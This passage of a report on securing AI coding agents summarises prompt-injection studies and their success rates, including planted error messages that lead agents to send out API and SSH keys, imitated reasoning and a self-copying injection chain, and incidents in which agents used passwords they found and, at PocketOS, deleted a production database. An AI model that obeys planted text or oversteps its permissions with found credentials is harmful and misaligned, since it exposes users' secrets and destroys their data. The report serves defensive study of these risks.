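Those figures come from one project. Across all five projects, with Cursor choosing the model, the instructions succeeded in 68.2 per cent of attempts to get at credentials, 62.7 per cent of attempts to make a lasting change and 55.6 per cent of attempts to send data out. The last figure is based on only 45 attempts. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a matching command, even if the command didn't finish. In a sample they checked by hand, about 90 per cent of the successful attacks had run in full.

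These rates describe software from mid-2025. The same model did much worse in Cursor than in Copilot, which suggests the harness matters as well as the model. The attack's wording also mattered. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, removing the text that presented the command as a required first step reduced successes to one or none.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for this sensitivity to wording in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A harness marks each piece of text with a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. To test whether models rely on these marks, the researchers put identical web text under each mark and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. They then gave the models real users' messages marked as tool output. In four open models, the classifier still rated this text 76 to 88 per cent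 likely to come from a user. The models appeared to identify the source mainly by how the text sounded.

Ye and colleagues tested an attack on an agent whose only tool was a bash shell and which had access to a `.env` file, where developers commonly keep keys. The agent had to summarise one of 100 Wikipedia pages, each containing planted instructions to send the file to an outside server. With plain instructions, most models attempted the upload in 0 to 2 per cent of runs, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b did so in 26 per cent. When the researchers added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent.

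Ye and colleagues counted attempts to send the file, whether or not the upload worked. In 1,000 further attempts with varied wording, the agent complied with 2 per cent of the requests that the classifier rated least like a user's message and 70 per cent of those it rated most like one. They tested OpenAI models from 2025. They expect later training to help models recognise this trick, but think attackers will find others as long as models identify a speaker by style.

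In *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls part of the software that the agent is working on. In the experiment, this was the server behind a small to-do application. The agent had to repair a failing test, so it couldn't ignore the server's error messages, which included harmful advice presented as the fix.

The researchers tried ten harmful actions with five models and versions of the application in four programming languages. In a simple research harness, 2,845 of 3,000 attempts succeeded, or 94.8 per cent. The agents sent a dummy API key to the attacker's address in 94 per cent of attempts and a dummy SSH key in 98 per cent. Codex and Claude Code, with their default settings, resisted better:

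| | Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten actions | 61.3% | 58.7% |
| Sending out an API key | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Sending out an SSH key | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Adding the attacker's SSH key for later logins | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row depended on the wording. When the researchers described the same action as an ordinary repair, without the suspicious commands, it succeeded in 33.3 per cent of attempts with Codex and 40 per cent with Claude Code.

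If the agents had held placeholders instead of real keys, the two of the ten actions that involved stealing a credential would have yielded nothing of value. Hiding keys would not have affected the other eight, which included installing an untrusted package, deleting the agent's history and repeating a test a hundred times to run up the bill.

The same text also worked much better in some places than in others. Fu and colleagues put identical instructions in a documentation file, in a log and in an error message that answered the agent's own request, and made sure the agent read them each time:

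| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error message | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A test that plants instructions only in documents could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is. Tool servers return error messages too, so the result is relevant to agents without a shell.

In another experiment, the planted instructions told the agent to report its computer's network address and copy the instructions into a new test file. A second agent, with no memory of the first, ran that file and did the same. With each of three models, the chain continued through all five steps the researchers allowed. This is a problem for the Rule of Two, which applies to a single session. A session that reads strangers' text but has no private data could leave such a file for a later session that has private data.

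Adding a general warning about misleading error messages to the agent's standing instructions left the attack success rate at 94.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed list of forbidden actions reduced those rates to 6 and 11.3 per cent, but the agents then completed only 60.7 and 20.7 per cent of comparable legitimate requests. In July 2026, other researchers reported that planted text could also mislead agents in automated review pipelines, which read proposed code changes without anyone watching.

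Anthropic's latest figures are much better. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July 2026, using 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic's report, which Willison quotes, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. It could be higher than that, because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios and so were not fully independent.

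The result suggests that newer models and automatic checks resist injection far better than the agents of 2025 did. It doesn't contradict the high rates that Fu and colleagues found, since they tested an older Claude model with different attacks. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that any check could catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a malicious program that fetches files before the tests, because the command looks like normal development work. He also considers even 99 per cent protection a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

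### CapScope and the cost of narrower permissions

Bouras and colleagues took a different approach. Their harness, CapScope, doesn't try to recognise planted instructions or make the model ignore them. It decides beforehand which actions each agent may take:

1. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
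2. The harness turns this prediction into a list of permissions for the whole task and stores it where the model can't change it.
3. The main agent hands out parts of the work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent gets only the permissions for its own part, and none that are missing from the task's list.
4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it, and refuses calls they don't cover.

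In a repair task, one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. If the test output contains a planted instruction to change a source file, the harness blocks the test-running sub-agent from following it, because that sub-agent has no write permission. The editing sub-agent has write permission but hasn't read the instruction.

The researchers compared four sets of permissions on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in five kinds of text, including a README file, a code comment and test output, and ran each combination three times with the model Qwen3.5-flash. The instructions were to take an ordinary but unnecessary action, such as writing to a project file.

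| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list of forbidden actions had almost no effect because it didn't include the planted actions. The shared task list helped somewhat, but it had to allow changes to source code so that one agent could make the repair, and the agent that read the planted text had the same permission.

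CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted harness, a difference small enough to be chance. In two of its seven failures, the first prediction left out permission to edit the file that needed repair. In two others, the test-running agent found the correct fix, but the fix never reached the agent that could apply it. The remaining three repairs worked but ran out of time.

The larger drawback was running time, which more than doubled on average. The median was lower, at 208 seconds, because five runs reached the 15-minute limit and raised the average. The model often retried a forbidden action after a refusal, which added to the delay. A person could have stopped those attempts, but the experiment allowed no human intervention.

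The model was still easy to mislead, and it proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs. The action went through in three runs, all with the instructions in an `AGENTS.md` file. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can still succeed if a permission is broader than the step requires, or if planted text influences how the main agent divides the work.

The researchers also warn that CapScope is "not a confidentiality mechanism". An agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy data between them, and the permitted search commands can search files the agent has no permission to read. A permitted test command also runs whatever code the project contains. The researchers therefore recommend adding a sandbox. They tested CapScope with one model and on small tasks, and larger projects might need permissions that are harder to predict.

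None of these four studies compares a shell directly with a tool server. Ye et al. gave their agent only a shell, and Liu et al. and Fu et al. tested only agents that could run commands. CapScope's agents had the same four tools, including bash, in every condition. A direct comparison would give the same model the same task and the same planted text, once with a shell and once with a narrow server, and count both successful attacks and completed tasks.

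The attack on Antigravity is a small example of what such a test might find. The project's settings blocked the agent's file-reading tools from opening a `.env` file containing Amazon cloud keys. The agent then used its shell to print the file.

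## How large the damage is under each arrangement

An agent can do as much damage by mistake as under an attacker's control, because it has the same tools and credentials in both cases. Mistakes may now be the more common cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents involving AI agents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Of the 72 incidents in real use, 32 involved data loss and 10 data disclosure. More people were probably using agents and reporting their failures in 2026, so the counts don't show that agents became more error-prone.

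### The parts of a blast radius

The damage depends on which resources the agent can reach, which operations it can carry out on them, how long it can continue, and what it can do to the machine it runs on.

The triage agent's token covers 40 repositories, but the agent may be able to reach other resources too. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, some researchers count everything a user or program can reach in a permission graph, a map of who has access to what. Suppose one of the 40 repositories contains the workflow that deploys the company's website. An agent that can edit this workflow may be able to change the website and use the workflow's cloud credentials, although its own token works only on the code host.

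Reading can disclose private code, writing can add a fault or a back door, and deleting can destroy work.

An attacker who copies the token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it, while one who can act only through the agent usually loses access when the session ends.

Damage to the local machine doesn't depend on the token. An agent with a shell on a developer's laptop can delete any file the developer can, including work that exists nowhere else. Running the shell in a sandbox limits the damage to the sandbox's own files and any writable folders the developer shares with it.

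### The triage agent in numbers

The number of repositories times the number of kinds of operation times the number of days gives a rough index of the damage an agent could do to the code host. The table assumes that sessions with a proxy or remote tools last two hours.

| Arrangement | Repositories × operations × days | Product | What the agent can damage locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell with the 365-day token | 40 × 3 × 365 | 43,800 | Anything its user account can change |
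| Local tool server beside an unrestricted shell | 40 × 3 × 365 | 43,800 | Anything its user account can change |
| Shell with a one-hour token, which an attacker steals | 40 × 3 × 1/24 | 5 | Anything its user account can change |
| Proxy without path rules | 40 × 3 × 1/12 | 10 | The sandbox and writable shared folders |
| Proxy with path rules | 1 × 2 × 1/12 | about 0.17 | The sandbox and writable shared folders |
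| Two narrow remote tools, no shell | 1 × 2 × 1/12 | about 0.17 | Nothing through these tools |

The local tool server makes no difference in this example because it runs under the agent's account and the shell can read the server's token. In the last two rows, the agent can read issues and write labels and comments. With the two remote tools, the harness supplies the issues. Even 0.17 overstates the access in these rows because the agent can't read or change any code.

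The figure for the one-hour token holds only if the thief can't renew the token. If the shell can also read a 30-day refresh token, the product rises to 40 × 3 × 30, or 3,600.

The proxy without path rules has a higher product than the stolen token only because its session is an hour longer. In practice it is easier to contain, because the company can cut off the attacker by stopping the agent. Stopping it after ten minutes reduces the product from 10 to about 0.8. But if the company runs the agent in back-to-back sessions all year and the same planted issue hijacks every one, the product is 43,800 again.

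### What the product leaves out

The product falls by a factor of about 263,000 from the first row to the last. Shorter access accounts for a factor of 4,380 and narrower access for a factor of 60. The product exaggerates the value of short sessions, because deleting a repository takes about a second. An agent with a one-hour token could delete all 40 in under a minute if the code host didn't slow it down.

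Without the time factor, the first four arrangements come out at 120 and the last two at 2. This comparison is better for sudden, irreversible damage. The time factor matters more when an attacker wants to spend months copying each new version of the company's private code.

The product also gives every repository the same weight, although one may contain an abandoned website and another the payroll system. Credentials differ just as much. iTnews reports that the secrets Apiiro found in Claude Code settings files included a software agency's production token for the payments company Square and the owner password for a medical-records app's database. A simple count gives each of these the same weight as the password to a test database.

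The product is zero for an agent with a shell and no outside credentials, but the agent could still erase a week's work that the developer hadn't uploaded.

### What each control reduces

A narrower scope reduces the resources and operations available to an agent, so it limits even the damage done in the first second. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) summarises advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, to give tools the minimum scope and run them with the user's permissions. Running them this way stops an agent from exceeding its user's rights, but the agent of a developer with full access to 40 repositories would still have full access to all 40.

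Read-only access cuts the three kinds of operation to one. For a year-long token, the product falls to 40 × 1 × 365, or 14,600. The agent can no longer delete anything with that token, but it can still disclose all the code.

A restricted account may also give an agent access to a stronger one. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested agents with restricted accounts on a database whose settings table contained the administrator's name and password. One task blocked the agent from deleting an audit log, to see whether it would use the password. No agent did in 288 trials, but the agents looked in the table in only three trials and never saw the password, so the result doesn't show restraint. In 127 trials, the agent tried to log in under guessed names such as `admin` and `root`, and the database refused every attempt.

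In the main set of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents saw the administrator's password in 106 and used it in 24. They changed the database or its structure in 22 of those trials, and two ended in permanent data loss. The researchers had not planned this count in advance. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, accounted for all 24 cases, and larger models may behave differently. Still, a read-only account offers little protection if it can read the administrator's password.

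Shorter token lifetimes mainly limit the damage from stolen and forgotten tokens. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a token can outlive the consent that justified it. For example, a developer may approve a token for one afternoon's migration and leave it on the laptop for a year. The survey found almost no research on retiring tokens in such cases. OAuth can supply short-lived, narrow tokens, but Trail of Bits notes that not every service supports it, so many tools still need long-term API keys.

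Revoking a stolen token also limits the time, but only after somebody notices a problem, and the thief keeps anything already copied. If the company revokes the token after three days, the product is 40 × 3 × 3, or 360.

Many owners evidently don't revoke exposed credentials quickly. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) describes a study by the security company GitGuardian of credentials that people had uploaded to GitHub in Claude Code's settings files since January 2025. About 17 per cent of the credentials (5,343 of 31,088 distinct ones) still worked when GitGuardian detected them. GitGuardian also found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single public Docker image, and revoking that token would make every copy of it useless.

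A rate limit caps the number of operations in a given period. If the code host permits one deletion a day, a two-hour session can destroy one repository instead of 40. A limit on downloads can similarly slow theft. But rate limits don't help when a single operation, such as deleting the only production database, does all the damage.

An audit log can shorten an attack by helping a company notice it sooner, and it shows which changes to reverse, but it doesn't block anything. To do this well, the log has to identify the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to prove their identity, examined five incidents and found that services could not distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. If the triage agent uses a developer's token, the code host's log will probably name the developer. Giving the agent its own account avoids this. The log should also be stored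 where the agent can't edit it.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents ran without approval prompts on machines that held production database credentials. During ordinary debugging, two agents issued `DROP TABLE` commands, which delete whole tables, against production systems. In both cases the table was temporary and the developer intended to rebuild it, so the company lost no data and did not treat the commands as security incidents. Nothing in the set-up would have stopped an agent from deleting a table that customers needed. The case is anonymous and does not show how common such set-ups are.

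A record of completed actions can also prevent repeated ones. *Always-On Agents* describes how, after a harness restarts from a saved point, the agent may write a slightly different version of a request it has already made, which the service then treats as new. The triage agent might post a duplicate comment, but an agent that makes payments could pay twice. The remedy is to record the result of each outside action and reuse it after a restart.

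### Hush Security's survey of configuration files

In September 2026, the security company Hush Security published a survey of the credentials developers put in MCP configuration files. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, the researchers searched public GitHub repositories for the configuration filenames of major coding agents and analysed about 82,000 files. They recorded whether each place where a credential could go, such as an environment variable or an authentication header, held an actual value, a reference to a value stored elsewhere, a placeholder or nothing.

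Twelve per cent of these credential slots contained a hardcoded secret. Apiiro found secrets in only 1.1 per cent of the Claude Code settings files it examined, but those files aren't designed to hold credentials, and it counted files rather than slots.

Hush identified secrets using providers' known formats, the names and lengths of values, and Shannon entropy, a measure of how random a string is. Fifty-five per cent of the hardcoded secrets had no recognisable provider format, so a scanner that relies on such formats would miss them.

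The survey also covered scope and expiry:

- Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53 per cent gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database.
- Of those with a defined expiry policy, 80 per cent did not expire by default.
- Of all hardcoded credentials, 24 per cent were of types that are both broad and non-expiring by design.

Almost a quarter of the exposed credentials therefore resembled the triage agent's broad token, and most of these would have no end date. The first two percentages apply only to credentials that Hush could classify, so multiplying them doesn't give the share that were both broad and non-expiring. They also describe types of credential, and the owner of a particular key may have set an expiry date or given it fewer permissions than usual.

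Hush treats its figures as lower bounds because GitHub's search leaves out forks, covers only the main branch of each repository, and limits the results for each query. That makes sense for the number of exposed credentials, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the files the search missed differ from those it found. People who publish their configuration files may also be less careful than those who keep them private.

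The researchers did not try to log in with any of the credentials, so some may already have stopped working. A separate 2026 survey, which *Agent Authenticator* cites, found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or about 9 per cent, were valid.

Hush also examined the history of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials, as far back as seven versions. In 243 of them, someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in an earlier version.

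### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published a first-hand account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, part of the code editor Cursor, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging (test) environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, which it decided to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. According to Crane, the agent searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it in a single `curl` request to Railway's `volumeDelete` operation.

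The volume held the production database. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume. The most recent backup he could still use was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

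Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that Railway restored the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site.

Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane created his token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works on developer relations at Railway, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token could be limited to a single environment. Crane's token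 covered the whole account.

Crane was apparently wrong that Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment or resource. But Abdelwahab mentions limits by operation only for OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications, and he doesn't describe a token that could manage only domains. He also concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

The agent's instructions included a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions clearly did not prevent the deletion. Crane argues that such rules are only advice and that services must enforce limits themselves.

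### Which arrangement would have prevented the loss?

A local tool server would have made no difference as long as the agent also had a shell that could read the file containing the token.

A short-lived token would probably have helped. Abdelwahab describes this token as long-lived, and it was left over from earlier work on domains, so a one-hour token would most likely have expired before the agent found it. But the deletion took only nine seconds, so the agent could still have done it with a newly issued one-hour token.

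A narrower token might not have helped either. A project token for staging should not have been able to delete a production volume, but if Crane needed to manage the domains of his live service, he would have needed a production token. The agent could presumably have deleted the database with that token too if it was left in a readable file, so Crane also needed to keep the agent away from the file.

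With a proxy that injects credentials and a sandbox that contained no real tokens, the result would have depended on what the proxy allowed. The request would have failed if PocketOS had given the agent no Railway credential, but the deletion would still have succeeded if the proxy had added the account token to every Railway request.

Rules that check only the method and path would not have stopped it, because Railway's API uses GraphQL. OpenShell's GraphQL rules could refuse `volumeDelete` altogether, but they could not allow the agent to delete staging volumes while protecting production ones, because the volume's identifier is in an argument.

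A remote tool server without a deletion tool would also have prevented the loss, if the agent had no shell or its shell could not reach the token. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own remote MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent may access. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so his claim that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. If PocketOS had connected this server but left the account token on the developer's machine, the agent could still have sent the `curl` request.

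The mistake did so much damage because Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, and it also delays the deletion of backups. This protects customers whatever tools their agents use, as long as someone notices the mistake in time. It doesn't protect them against an agent that overwrites records without deleting the volume, or one that sends the database to a stranger.
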